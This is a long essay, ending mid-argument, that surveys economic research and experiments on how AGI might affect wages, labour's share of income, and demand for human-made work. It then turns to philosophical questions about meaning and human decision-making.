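Suppose a care agency has an AI that can write either 100 reports or 10 care plans in an hour. A person can write either one report or half a care plan in that time. The AI has an absolute advantage at both, since it is 100 times as fast at reports and 20 times as fast at plans.

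But the agency gives up 10 reports for every plan the AI writes and only two for every plan the person writes, so she has a comparative advantage in plans. Say the agency has 10 hours of AI time and 40 hours of her time each week, and needs 60 plans and as many reports as it can get. If she writes reports, she produces 40, and the AI spends six hours on the plans and four on another 400 reports, for a total of 440. If she writes plans instead, she produces 20, and the AI writes the other 40 in four hours and 600 reports in the remaining six. The agency gets 160 more reports when she writes plans.

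Her pay is a separate matter. In an hour she writes half a plan, which would take the AI three minutes, and the agency won't pay more for her hour than for those three minutes. If an hour of AI time costs $1,000, she can earn at most $50 an hour. If it costs $20, she can earn at most $1. In general,

highest wage = price of an AI-hour × (her output per hour ÷ the AI's output per hour)

Her comparative advantage is the same in both cases because it depends only on how fast she and the AI work. Plans are still her best option because they pay $1 an hour, while reports would pay 20 cents.

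Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, uses an equivalent condition to argue that machines won't do everything. As AI improves, employers want more compute and less labour, so wages fall relative to the price of compute until it is cheaper to employ people for some tasks. This is a good argument against mass unemployment, but it relies on labour becoming cheaper relative to compute, and Hendrickson grants that comparative advantage is little comfort if everyone ends up earning only enough to survive.

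Even the $1 job might not exist. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* points out that nobody employs chimpanzees, because training them and communicating with them would cost more than their work is worth. If managing the care planner costs the agency $3 for every hour she works, she can still earn up to $47 an hour when AI time is expensive. When AI time is cheap, managing her costs more than the $1 her work is worth, so the agency would lose money even if she worked for free.

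### A world with AGI and unlimited growth in compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where wages and the price of compute would settle in the long run. The model has two premises:

1. AGI arrives, so that for every kind of work there is some finite amount of compute that can do it.
2. The total amount of compute keeps growing without limit.

Under the first premise, AI could do all the work, but using it might not be worthwhile. Imitating an excellent therapist might take so much compute that paying the therapist would be cheaper. Restrepo assumes, though, that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch, and asks whether anyone would refuse a sick child a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch.

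He then divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, unless its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, science and policing. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed. This may be true of crafts, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics.

For each kind of work, the amount done is

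X = L + Q ÷ α

where L is the work people do, Q is the compute used for it, and α is the compute needed to match one person. A small example shows what follows. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and needs calculation and nursing, both of which are bottlenecks:

output = √(calculation × nursing)

One unit of compute does one unit of calculation, and a worker can do one unit of either calculation or nursing. At first AI can't nurse, and compute and labour each make the other more valuable. With 100 units of compute, all the workers nurse, output is 100, and one more worker would add 0.5, so a competitive market pays a wage of 0.5. With 400 units of compute, each nurse has more calculation to work with, so output rises to 200 and the wage to 1.

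Now suppose AI can nurse too, but needs four units of compute to match one worker. As compute grows, extra calculation adds less and less while extra nursing becomes more valuable, and beyond 400 units it pays to spend some compute on nursing. From then on, a nurse is worth exactly as much to the economy as four more units of compute, because that is what she saves. We can therefore count everything in units of compute. The best use of the total is to put half into each kind of work, which gives

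output = ¼ × (compute + 4 × workers)

Compute and labour now add together instead of multiplying. One more worker adds 1 to output no matter how much compute there is, so her wage stays at 1.

| Compute | Output if AI can't nurse | Wage if AI can't nurse | Output if AI can nurse | Wage if AI can nurse | Labour's share if AI can nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
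| 400 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 632 | 3.2 | 1,100 | 1 | 9% |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 10,100 | 1 | 1% |

Restrepo proves that this happens with any number of tasks. AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, and

output = A × (compute + compute needed to replace the workers) + supplementary work

Here A is the output that one more unit of compute adds (¼ in the example), and the workers in the brackets are those who compete with AI. Each earns A times the compute needed to replace her. People whose main work is supplementary and not automated earn less than that, because otherwise automating their work would be profitable. A hotel porter might therefore keep his job permanently, but only because he costs less than the compute that could replace him.

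Wages stop rising while compute keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. This could take decades. The paper cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers managed about 10²¹ in 2023. By a rough calculation, the world's computing power would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold to match eight billion brains, which would take 33 to 46 years if it doubled every two years. Labour's share would fall much sooner if AI could do a worker's job with far less compute than a brain uses, as a calculator does with a bookkeeper's sums.

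### Higher wages and a vanishing share

In the example, workers' pay doubles from 0.5 to 1 while their share of income falls from 50% to 1%. Restrepo shows that average wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. Suppose 1% of the workforce moved to a zone without AI. They would produce what they produced before AGI, and the rest of the economy would lose the output they now add, which equals their current wages. A competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the move can't raise total output. Their current wages must therefore be at least as high as their wages before AGI.

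So people could earn more than they do today even if the economy hardly needed them. If half the workers in the last row of the table stopped working, output would fall by about 0.5%, from 10,100 to 10,050. With 100 units of compute, the same loss of workers would reduce output by 29%. Restrepo's title refers to this difference.

The result is about the average, so some workers can lose. It also compares against an economy with no compute, not today's economy. If the economy in the example already has 40,000 units of compute when AI becomes able to nurse, wages fall by 90%, from 10 to 1, while output rises fivefold. Nurses would still earn twice what nurses did before computers.

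Restrepo therefore distinguishes two paths to AGI. If compute is scarce, wages adjust gradually and total wages rise along the way. If compute is plentiful but algorithms are lacking, workers can suddenly lose most of their pay when someone discovers how to automate their job. In Korinek and Suh's model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, which Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* summarises, wages similarly collapse when machines take over the last task. Until then, people can charge a premium because only they can do it.

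Wages level off in the example partly because it leaves out new technology. In a second version of his model, AI also does the scientific research that makes all work more productive, and the equations then imply that wages keep rising. If compute grows by 20% a year and technology improves at half that rate, wages grow by 10% a year and output by 30%, so labour's share still approaches zero. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) cites an earlier model by Ray and Mookherjee in which real wages rise without limit while labour's share approaches zero.

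### Doesn't Ricardo's argument protect people?

Restrepo argues that AI and people can't permanently divide bottleneck work, with AI doing some jobs and people doing the rest. If AI did only calculation and people did only nursing, the economy would have more and more calculation but a fixed amount of nursing, which wastes compute. People often expect such a division when they apply to AI the idea of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries.

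He also points out that Ricardo's example requires only one of the two countries to specialise. When one country is much larger, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price. Similarly, in the care agency, the person writes only plans but the AI writes both reports and plans, so a plan is worth only what it costs the AI to write one. Comparative advantage still determines which task the person should do, but she now has to compete with the AI at that task.

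In *Discussion*, a response to the paper, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute could ever replace an athlete, since human struggle is much of what people pay to watch. This could matter a lot to athletes' wages, but the economists think it matters little for growth, because the economy can keep growing if AI does enough of the other work.

They are also much less confident that workers would gain, because today's economy is already partly automated. If AI takes over mostly expert tasks from here, wages could fall, as they did for the inventory clerks in Autor and Thompson's study. This is a strong objection to reading the theorem as a forecast for people working now, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which makes a different comparison.

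Another objection is that the model assumes that compute grows, without accounting for who would pay for it. Thompson and colleagues note that yearly improvements in microprocessor performance slowed from 52% around 2000 to 4% in 2015–2018. They also cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, in which people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. If compute stopped growing at 300 units in the nursing example, nobody would ever use AI to nurse, even though it could do the job. The fall in labour's share depends on the second premise, that compute grows, at least as much as on the first.

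### If compute stays scarce

The writer Noah Smith is more hopeful about wages. In Noahpinion, he accepts that AI may become better than people at everything but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs, often the same ones as now. In his example, a gigaflop of compute can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. Using the compute for the appointment would mean giving up $1,000 of value, so the compute goes to engineering and the human doctor sees the patient, even though the AI is five times better at it.

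The example depends on a gigaflop costing $2,000. Suppose compute became so plentiful that the price fell to $100. A patient could then pay $100 for an AI appointment worth $1,000, and wouldn't choose the human doctor even if she worked for free. In this case she can't make up for being worse by charging less, because the patient needs only one appointment.

Smith answers that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising however much compute there is. If income per person reached $10 million, he writes, rich people would readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor. But they would pay a human doctor that much only if an AI appointment cost more or if they specifically wanted a human.

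Restrepo's basic model supports half of this answer. In the nursing example, one more unit of compute adds 0.5 to output when there are 100 units and 0.25 when there are 400 or more. Because the value of compute never falls to zero, abundance alone doesn't make people's work worthless. But that value doesn't keep rising unless technology keeps improving, and the wages it allows may be too low to live on.

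Smith's conclusion depends on AI having a limit that people don't share. Compute could be that limit, because people don't need it. He cites Rock's law, according to which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as evidence that energy isn't the only constraint on compute. Energy can't be that limit, because people need it too. If AI's owners can easily turn energy into compute, they could bid up the price of energy until other people can't afford fuel or food. Smith compares this to the way growing crops for export is thought to have worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s, when markets sent resources to richer people far away.

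When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he said many readers had taken it as a promise. He now presents it as a case for laws that keep data centres from taking too much land and energy. This makes the argument easier to defend but less reassuring, because people's wages would depend on governments passing and enforcing those laws.

### If land and energy run short

A 2025 essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, predicts that wages will probably fall below subsistence eventually, meaning that a person couldn't stay alive on her pay alone. It starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

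output = technology × labourᵃ × capitalᵇ × landᶜ

The three exponents add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. AGI that can do any job counts as labour. Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, and AI multiplies the amount of labour by 1,000. If factories, roads and other capital don't grow, each worker has far less to work with, and wages fall by 94%. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, wages fall by only half, because only land hasn't grown. If both labour and capital grow a million-fold, wages fall by 75%.

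Better technology raises wages in the same equation. Doubling the level of technology would cancel out the 1,000-fold growth in labour and capital. According to the essay, AI-driven innovation could plausibly keep wages up for many years after AGI, as innovation has since the Industrial Revolution. But innovation can't continue for ever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding more AI and capital to the same amount of land pushes wages down, as population growth did for most of history.

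In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence, because workers starved and the resulting shortage pushed wages back up. With AI workers, wages could stay below that level. Owners can keep adding AI workers as long as each one earns more than it costs to run, and running one could cost much less than feeding a person.

A person could also go hungry without a pay cut if land became more expensive. Suppose the land used to grow her food rents for $500 a year, and a data-centre company offers $40,000 a year for it. A farmer who matched that offer would have to charge her more than $40,000 a year for the food, which she couldn't afford if she earned $30,000.

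The essay puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses, and the equation doesn't imply any dates. The long-run argument is stronger than the 20-year estimate, because the estimate requires AI to multiply much faster than capital and technology grow within a generation. Both the argument and the estimate depend on AI's owners being free to outbid everyone else for land and energy.

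Restrepo accepts that his proof that average wages rise fails if land is scarce, because people in the zone without AI would have to compete for it. He replies that the total of wages and land rents would still rise. That would help a farmer who owns her fields, but a tenant could end up paying higher rent out of a lower wage.

Epoch AI adds that low wages needn't mean poverty, since people could live on investments, government support or charity. For that reason it is "broadly optimistic" about human welfare, though it doesn't rule out people losing their wealth to expropriation or violence.

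### A shrinking set of jobs

Wages can also fall because too many people compete for the jobs that remain. In models that the economist Daniel Susskind published in 2016 and 2020, machines take over more and more tasks, and people crowd into the shrinking set in which they keep a comparative advantage. Giving people those tasks is always efficient, but there may not be enough demand for the tasks, and wages can fall to zero.

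Suppose a town's 1,000 workers do 50 kinds of work, and machines take over all but gardening, so everyone becomes a gardener. If the town spends $2 million a year on gardening, they earn $2,000 each. If AI has made people rich enough to spend $60 million, they earn $60,000 each. Susskind's pessimistic result depends on spending on the remaining tasks not rising as workers move into them, and on new tasks appearing too slowly. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* argues, more optimistically, that even if AI automates 99% of tasks, the remaining 1% could employ almost everyone.

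Which people keep their jobs may depend less on how skilled they are than on what the AI is good at. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes an economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at coding and writing but help others work together. Firms in this economy can also run any number of copies of an AI, at a cost of 1 each.

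When the AI matches the average person, all 14 people keep working, because a team of coders and writers is better than either alone. But specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. When the AI is better than anyone at coding and writing but still coordinates badly, coordinators earn slightly more than specialists (0.48 against 0.39). When it is also better at coordinating, the coordinators lose their jobs, while the specialists keep theirs through comparative advantage. The paper presents these as scenarios rather than forecasts, and the last one applies only just after AI becomes better at coordinating.

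People in this economy accept such low wages because they would get only 0.25 without working. In another version they would get 1, perhaps from a benefit or from work at home. In that version, all 12 specialists lose their jobs at once when AI becomes good enough at coordinating to make AI-only firms cheaper. So a generous basic income could turn a fall in wages into a fall in employment, which many people would prefer even though it looks worse in the statistics.

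### The comparison with horses

Pessimists often compare workers with horses. The number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, as railways and steam engines spread. By 1960 only about 3 million farm horses and mules were left, according to Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026). England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, observes that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have stayed employed, but it "did not pay for their feed".

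Horses kept their comparative advantage even as machines replaced them, which is a good reason to doubt that comparative advantage alone guarantees people a living. Their history also shows that a long rise in employment doesn't prove the next machine will be harmless.

The comparison with horses is weaker as a prediction about people. *AGI will not make labor worthless* gives three differences. Engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, but AI isn't that close a substitute for people. People can use new technology and capital to produce more, which horses couldn't. And people own the AI, so they can spend the income from it on things that other people make. The essay concedes, though, that even guaranteed work may not pay enough to eat. According to a follow-up, *What about the horses*, some critics agreed that human labour would keep some value but thought it might be worth less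 than people need to survive.

The first difference disappears if AGI can do every job. The second then depends on how fast technology that makes people more productive improves compared with full automation. In a simple simulation in *Learning more from horse employment history*, people can stay employed at wages above subsistence indefinitely if that technology improves fast enough, but they eventually become obsolete if it improves by 1–2% a year while full automation improves by 10% or more.

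Of the differences between people and horses, ownership is the most likely to last, but it protects only people who own assets. A nurse with no savings is in much the same economic position as a horse, except that she can vote and most governments would not let her starve.

A different objection, from Economic Forces, is that horses had basically one job, while people can move to whatever work customers will pay for. If AI makes accountancy cheaper, customers spend what they save on something else, perhaps a restaurant meal or a nurse for an elderly parent. Demand for human labour would vanish only if nothing anyone bought involved human work at any stage, from the farm to the checkout. That condition is hard to meet, but most horses disappeared without demand for them vanishing completely. It is harder to say whether buyers will still want a human when a machine does the job better.

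### A small share of a much larger income

Workers don't necessarily become poorer when their share of income falls. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the US economy up to 2030 for Anthropic's research institute. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, labour's share of income falls from 60% to about 45%, and the economy is about 32% larger than it would have been without AI. Tabarrok (2026) emphasises in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that workers as a group would then earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because 45% of 1.32 is about 60% of 1.

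That total includes large losses for some of them, since nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in the scenario. The scenario also stops far short of AI that can do every job. Economic Forces considers a case closer to that, in which 85% of spending goes to things that involve no human labour and people do 30% of the work in the rest. Labour's share is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%. For total pay to match what it is at a 60% share, the economy would have to be more than 13 times larger. That would take about 19 years at 15% growth a year, the rate that Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches by 2030, and 131 years at 2%.

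If wages don't keep up, people will need some of the income that goes to compute. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. The sums could be small relative to the economy. In the last row of the nursing example, compute earns 10,000 and the 100 workers earn a total of 100, so a 1% tax on compute income would raise enough to double the workers' incomes. Workers would still have to persuade the owners of the compute to pay the tax, or have the power to force them.

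## Does human work keep its value when a machine does it better?

After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov wondered whether anyone would still sponsor, watch or even play chess if the best player in the world was a machine. Human-computer teams didn't last, but chess between people did. At the end of 2022 the New York Times reported that the game hadn't been so popular since Bobby Fischer played Boris Spassky in 1972. Anyone with a laptop can watch two programs play far stronger chess for free, but most fans would rather watch people.

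Wages depend partly on whether buyers care that a person did the work. A care agency that only wants a finished plan won't pay a person more than the machine's plan would cost. A chess fan who wants to see a person play won't switch to a cheaper program, so the price of compute doesn't limit what the player can earn. If buyers wanted a person to do enough other kinds of work, people could earn a good living even in an economy where machines did everything better.

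### Why a buyer might prefer a person

Daniel Susskind, an economist in whose models people crowd into a shrinking set of jobs, gives three kinds of reason for preferring a human, including aesthetics and achievement. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire both the ceiling and the fact that a man painted it. People also enjoy watching someone push against human limits, so a race between two robots would be duller than one between the best human runners, however fast the robots were. Susskind attributes the popularity of chess partly to this enjoyment and partly to the beauty of a human mind finding the move.

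Susskind's remaining reason is empathy. Someone who is dying may want the company of a person who feels something of what she is going through. AI is already good at recognising emotions, but he doesn't expect it to feel them unless somebody builds a conscious AI.

He also thinks professionals tend to overrate empathy. Shoppers used to chat with the cashier, and taxpayers with their accountant, but most of them had come to pay for groceries or file a tax return, and many now use a machine for these tasks.

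Chess may also be an unusually favourable case for human work keeping its value. A win means something only because the rules restrict who may compete, which is why tournaments search players for hidden devices. Surgery is different because patients care about the result, so they would want the surgeon to use a better machine.

### From cheap goods to human services

The most detailed case that such preferences could support a large number of jobs comes from Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026). The argument has five steps:

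1. AI makes the goods it can produce much cheaper.
2. People can then buy more with the same money, so their real incomes rise.
3. As people get richer, they don't just buy more of everything. They spend a growing share of their income on different things.
4. Many of those things are ones whose value includes the person who provides them, such as lessons, care, live music and hospitality.
5. Jobs therefore move into this relational sector, as they once moved from farms to factories and offices.

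Suppose a household spends $50,000 a year on goods that AI can make and $10,000 on restaurants, childcare and piano lessons. If AI cuts the price of the goods by 80%, the household can buy the same goods for $10,000 and has $40,000 left over. If it spends half of that on more lessons and better childcare, its spending on services provided by people triples to $30,000.

There is good evidence for the first three steps. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, although Americans eat at least as much. Imas cites an analysis in which the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attribute more than 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes, and only about a quarter to changes in relative prices. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment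 and education.

The household in the example also has to keep its income, which it may lose if it earned that income by making the goods. Imas accepts that labour's share of total income may fall a long way. He claims only that it won't fall to zero, because rich people will keep wanting things that need a person.

The fourth step is the least certain. People can eat only so much, and they might also want only so many piano lessons. Imas answers that people want many things partly because other people want them and can't have them, and that this kind of desire is hard to satisfy however rich everyone becomes.

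### Paying for what others can't have

Imas and Madarász (2023) tested this in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* by having 118 people in small groups write down the most they would pay for a custom T-shirt. In some groups, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar a few people from buying. The median bid among those who could still buy was $5, compared with $2.50 in groups where everyone could.

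The effect was smaller in a later online experiment with 100 people and an art print. The median offer rose from $4 to $6 when 40 of the 100 would lose the chance to buy. About half the participants offered more when others were excluded, a quarter offered the same, and the rest offered less. In another experiment, exclusion made no difference to offers when bidders knew that the excluded people wanted the print no more than they did. This is good evidence that people were paying for something others wanted and couldn't have.

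But these results don't show that people will pay for human work. Nothing about the T-shirt depended on who made it. An AI company could make only ten of something and charge more for each. People also pay more for a house on the beach because it is exclusive, and the extra money goes to whoever owns the land.

Imas fills this gap in newer work with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints that differed in how much AI had contributed. Being the only copy, rather than one of many, added 44% to the value of human-made prints and 21% to the value of AI-made ones. Imas attributes the difference to people's feeling that AI could always make another one, whatever the seller promises.

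This supports the argument for art, and perhaps for tailored suits and famous chefs. It seems less relevant to most of the jobs he has in mind. Parents who pay for a good childminder want someone who is kind to their child, and few would pay double just because other families couldn't hire one. Demand for nurses, teachers and therapists would have to depend mainly on what Susskind calls empathy.

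### What people say and what they pay

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a human than for work by an AI. But they did not have to spend any money, and experiments with real money have found much weaker evidence that people will pay more.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first half of a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written the story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. Half the readers learned that an AI was the author, and the others were led to believe it was Brown. Everyone then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of dull transcription they would do, to read the ending. A random draw set the price, so they had no reason to exaggerate or understate their answers.

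Readers who thought the story was by an AI rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower overall and found it more predictable, less authentic and less worthy of a literary journal. But both groups offered about 18 cents and just under two and a half minutes of work. Even the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing didn't do so, although they lowered their ratings of the AI's story more than anyone else.

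Abel and Johnson asked for bids in the middle of the story, when readers may have wanted to know what happened next regardless of who or what wrote it. The label might matter more to someone choosing a book in a shop. People also bid in private, and part of the appeal of buying human work may be that others see you do it. The experiment could have missed a small premium for human work, but it makes a large one unlikely for this kind of reading.

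*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a larger market experiment that points the same way. People designed simple computer games by giving an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions. An AI made other games by giving the same agent a single instruction, with no chance to test the result. Players could pay up to a dollar to play a game instead of the plain version it started from. On average, they offered 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those by ordinary participants. The AI's games also beat those by professional designers and other creative workers, but by a smaller margin.

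Across the experiments, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when players didn't know who had designed each game and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling players that their money would go to the human designer didn't help either.

However, a person made the "human" games by telling an AI what to build. Someone who cares about human craft might reasonably see little difference between that and a game where an AI gave the instructions. The games also lasted about a minute, and the players never met the designers. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that their results extend to star musicians or novelists, and they can't rule out that buyers would pay more for work by someone they know.

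These experiments are bad news for people who make decent, anonymous work, such as stock illustrations or background music. Honest labels probably wouldn't save many of those jobs, and somebody would have to check the labels. In a study that Columbia Business School describes, people generally couldn't tell human art from AI art made to resemble it, even when they felt sure they could.

### Would anyone insist on a human therapist?

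Restrepo also asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a machine were far better. The answer depends on what the machine is better at. A client who wants to stop having panic attacks should choose whichever is better at stopping them. But if she mainly wants another person to know what happened to her, a machine can't give her that, because it isn't a person.

Most therapy probably involves some of each. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (2026) lists reasons that users of Ash, an AI therapy app, gave for preferring traditional therapy. Several complained that Ash was too positive or never challenged them, which its developers could fix. But one user was more likely to keep a promise made to a human, and another said that with Ash "there's no risk there. No stakes." A more capable Ash wouldn't necessarily change either of these.

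Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, as the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports. People supported automating 30% of the occupations given what AI could do in 2025, and 58% when they imagined an AI that did the job better and more cheaply.

*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces the study's abstract, which reports that 12% of occupations stayed off-limits to AI however good it was. On a scale of moral repugnance from 1 to 7, replacing clergy or childcare workers scored 5.9, marriage and family therapists 5.6, and athletes 5.5. Replacing file clerks scored 2.2.

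The survey measures what people think society should allow, but Abel and Johnson's readers show that people don't always pay for what they say they value. A parent who finds robot childcare repugnant may reconsider if a human childminder costs $60,000 a year and a robot costs $600.

Susskind points out that tastes can also change. Few people would keep preferring a human process no matter how much better the machine's results became. Many patients would choose a human therapist who helped 50% of clients over a machine that helped 55%, but far fewer would if the machine helped 95%. He adds that people might even come to prefer the machine. They could admire AI music because it drew on more experience than any one composer could have. Someone who confided in an assistant throughout childhood may not notice what it lacks compared with a person.

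### How many jobs, and for whom?

Imas notes that education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans, or roughly three in ten workers. That figure overestimates how many jobs depend on buyers wanting a person, because it includes hotel bookkeepers and hospital cleaners, whom most customers never meet. Patients also see human nurses today because no machine can do the job, so we can learn little from their choice about what they would prefer if a machine could.

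The number of jobs depends heavily on why people want a human. Millions can watch the same chess match, so even a very popular game supports few full-time players, but a therapist can listen to only one person at a time. If 1,000 adults each bought ten hours a week of someone's undivided attention, and each provider worked 30 hours a week, they would need about 333 providers. Demand for company could therefore create far more jobs than demand for achievement, if people want that much company from strangers.

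Pay for such services depends on the share of their income that rich people spend on them. In the last row of the nursing example, the owners of compute earn 100 times as much from it as all the workers earn together. If the owners spent just 5% of that income on services that have to come from a person, they could pay each worker five times the going wage. If they spent 0.5%, they could pay only half the going wage, and most workers would earn more by competing with machines.

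In a reply to Imas's essay, the economist Philip Trammell argues that we can't predict what everyone will buy in a richer future from what billionaires buy today. He accepts that since the Dark Ages, rich people have spent more on human performers than poor people have. But incomes have risen hundreds of times over since then, and people still spend almost nothing on human performers. He thinks this is because inventors keep coming up with new things to buy that don't need a performer, so the billionaires of the future will have choices that today's billionaires lack.

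This objection is serious for music and theatre, where a recording lets one performer entertain millions. It is weaker for care and education, which have taken a growing share of spending in rich countries. But that growth happened while machines were bad at this work, so we can't use it to predict what will happen when machines are good at it.

The jobs wouldn't suit everyone who had lost one. Imas often hears that not everyone can be an artist. He replies that workers don't have to be Picasso, and that their involvement only has to make a product feel made for someone. That may still be hard for someone who became an engineer to avoid dealing with the public. Friis and Riley also found that the occupations the public most wants to protect tend to pay better and disproportionately employ white people and women, so public sympathy could widen some inequalities while narrowing others.

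Imas is more worried about poorer countries, many of which have grown by making goods for richer ones. Suppose robots in Ohio start making the shirts that a factory in Bangladesh used to sell to Americans. American shoppers spend the savings on yoga classes, but that money goes to teachers in Ohio. The Bangladeshi workers lose their customers, and their neighbours aren't rich enough to pay them for personal services instead. Tourism, online teaching and emigration would help some of them. For the rest, his argument gives little reason for hope unless money reaches their country in another way.

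### Pride in work a machine could do

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, about 81% of the game designers were at least moderately proud of their games, and nearly half said they loved making them. Most had expected to beat the AI, but changed their minds as soon as they read its idea.

Partway through the study, two-thirds of the participants, chosen at random, watched the AI design a game. Their later games were more creative and polished than the other participants' games, but they were slightly less proud of them, by 0.14 standard deviations, and offered less to have them posted on a public website. Both drops are only just statistically significant, and enjoyment didn't clearly fall.

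In *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2021), the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation takes it away. They think the size of an achievement depends on how valuable the result is, how much the person contributed to it and how much effort they put in. When a machine does most of the work, the result may be valuable but no person can take much credit for it, which they call an achievement gap. This mirrors the more familiar worry that there may be nobody to blame when a machine causes harm.

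This seems right when the machine actually did the work. A manager who gets a theorem by asking an AI for it hasn't achieved much. But it is harder to see why an achievement should count for less just because a machine *could* have done it. Alfred Russel Wallace worked out natural selection independently of Darwin, and nobody thinks less of Darwin for that. The philosopher Gwen Bradford argues in *Achievement* (2015) that much of the value of an achievement lies in overcoming difficulty. Cars are faster than marathon runners, but they haven't made running 26 miles any less difficult.

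This reply is limited because most work isn't a sport. Suppose a researcher could spend ten years finding a cure that an AI would find this afternoon. If she keeps the AI switched off so that the cure can be hers, patients will die while she works. If she lets the AI find it and then works it out again, she has achieved something difficult, but she hasn't cured anyone. She can still take on the challenge, but she can no longer be useful by meeting it. Chess may have survived so well because its players were never useful in this way.

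How much people would miss this depends on their work. Many jobs offer little achievement now, and people value them for the money, the company or the routine. Being useful also seems to matter partly because others expect it. In *Changing Identity* (2014), the economists Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they had no job before or after. The feeling that they ought to have work had probably hurt them more than the lack of it. If nobody had to work, that feeling might fade.

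### If nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem. He argues that much of what people expect to do once machines do the work, such as hobbies and time with family, would lose its point too. People who go to the gym to get fit could take a pill instead. Shoppers would not need to browse to find what they like, because an AI could know their taste better than they do. Machines might even be better at some of what parents do for their children.

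He still thinks life in such a world could be extremely good. People could have great pleasure and richer experiences than anyone has now, and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole with a stick instead of carrying it there. Their traditions and relationships would still give them reasons to act.

The best reply is that a purpose is only pretend if people invent it just to have one. A climber with a rescue helicopter hovering beside her can leave whenever she gets bored, and nothing depends on whether she reaches the top. Many people want to be needed, not just busy, and making up a game can't make them needed.

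This is a strong objection to relying on games alone, but it doesn't apply to what people want from one another. If a girl wants her father to watch her in the school play, he has a reason to be there that he didn't invent and can't cancel. She wants him there even though a machine might be a more attentive audience. Similarly, the man who lost his father wanted to hear from his friend, however well her assistant could write.

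People would still be needed in this way however much machines improved, as long as they went on wanting each other, but they may not always. Angela, in the interviews by Beacock and colleagues, relied on a chatbot when she had few people to turn to. This may have been good for her, but if enough people do the same, fewer people will need to hear from their friends.

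## Must some decisions stay with people, however good AI becomes?

Wanting a person to do something is different from believing that a person ought to do it. Chess fans would rather watch people, but they see nothing wrong with a match between two programs. Many people would think it wrong to let a machine send someone to prison, even if its sentences were fairer than a judge's.

Daniel Susskind describes the belief that people should make certain decisions as a moral limit to automation. He argues that how long such a limit lasts depends on the reason for it. If people should decide because they get better results, the argument fails once AI outperforms them, but no improvement in AI can refute the view that it matters in itself for a person to decide.

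An argument can pass this test and still be outweighed. Someone who has promised to have lunch with a friend has a reason to go that doesn't depend on how good the lunch will be, but he should miss it if he has to take an injured stranger to hospital. Similarly, human judgement could always have some value, but sometimes less than what is lost by relying on it. Susskind expects that any moral limit people weigh against results will eventually be outweighed, and he thinks even purists will find their view harder to hold as machines improve.

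### Answering for a decision

One argument for keeping people in charge is about responsibility:

1. When a decision seriously affects someone, somebody should be answerable for it.
2. To be answerable, you have to be able to weigh the reasons, commit yourself to a decision and stand by it.
3. AI can't do that.
4. So a person has to make the decision.

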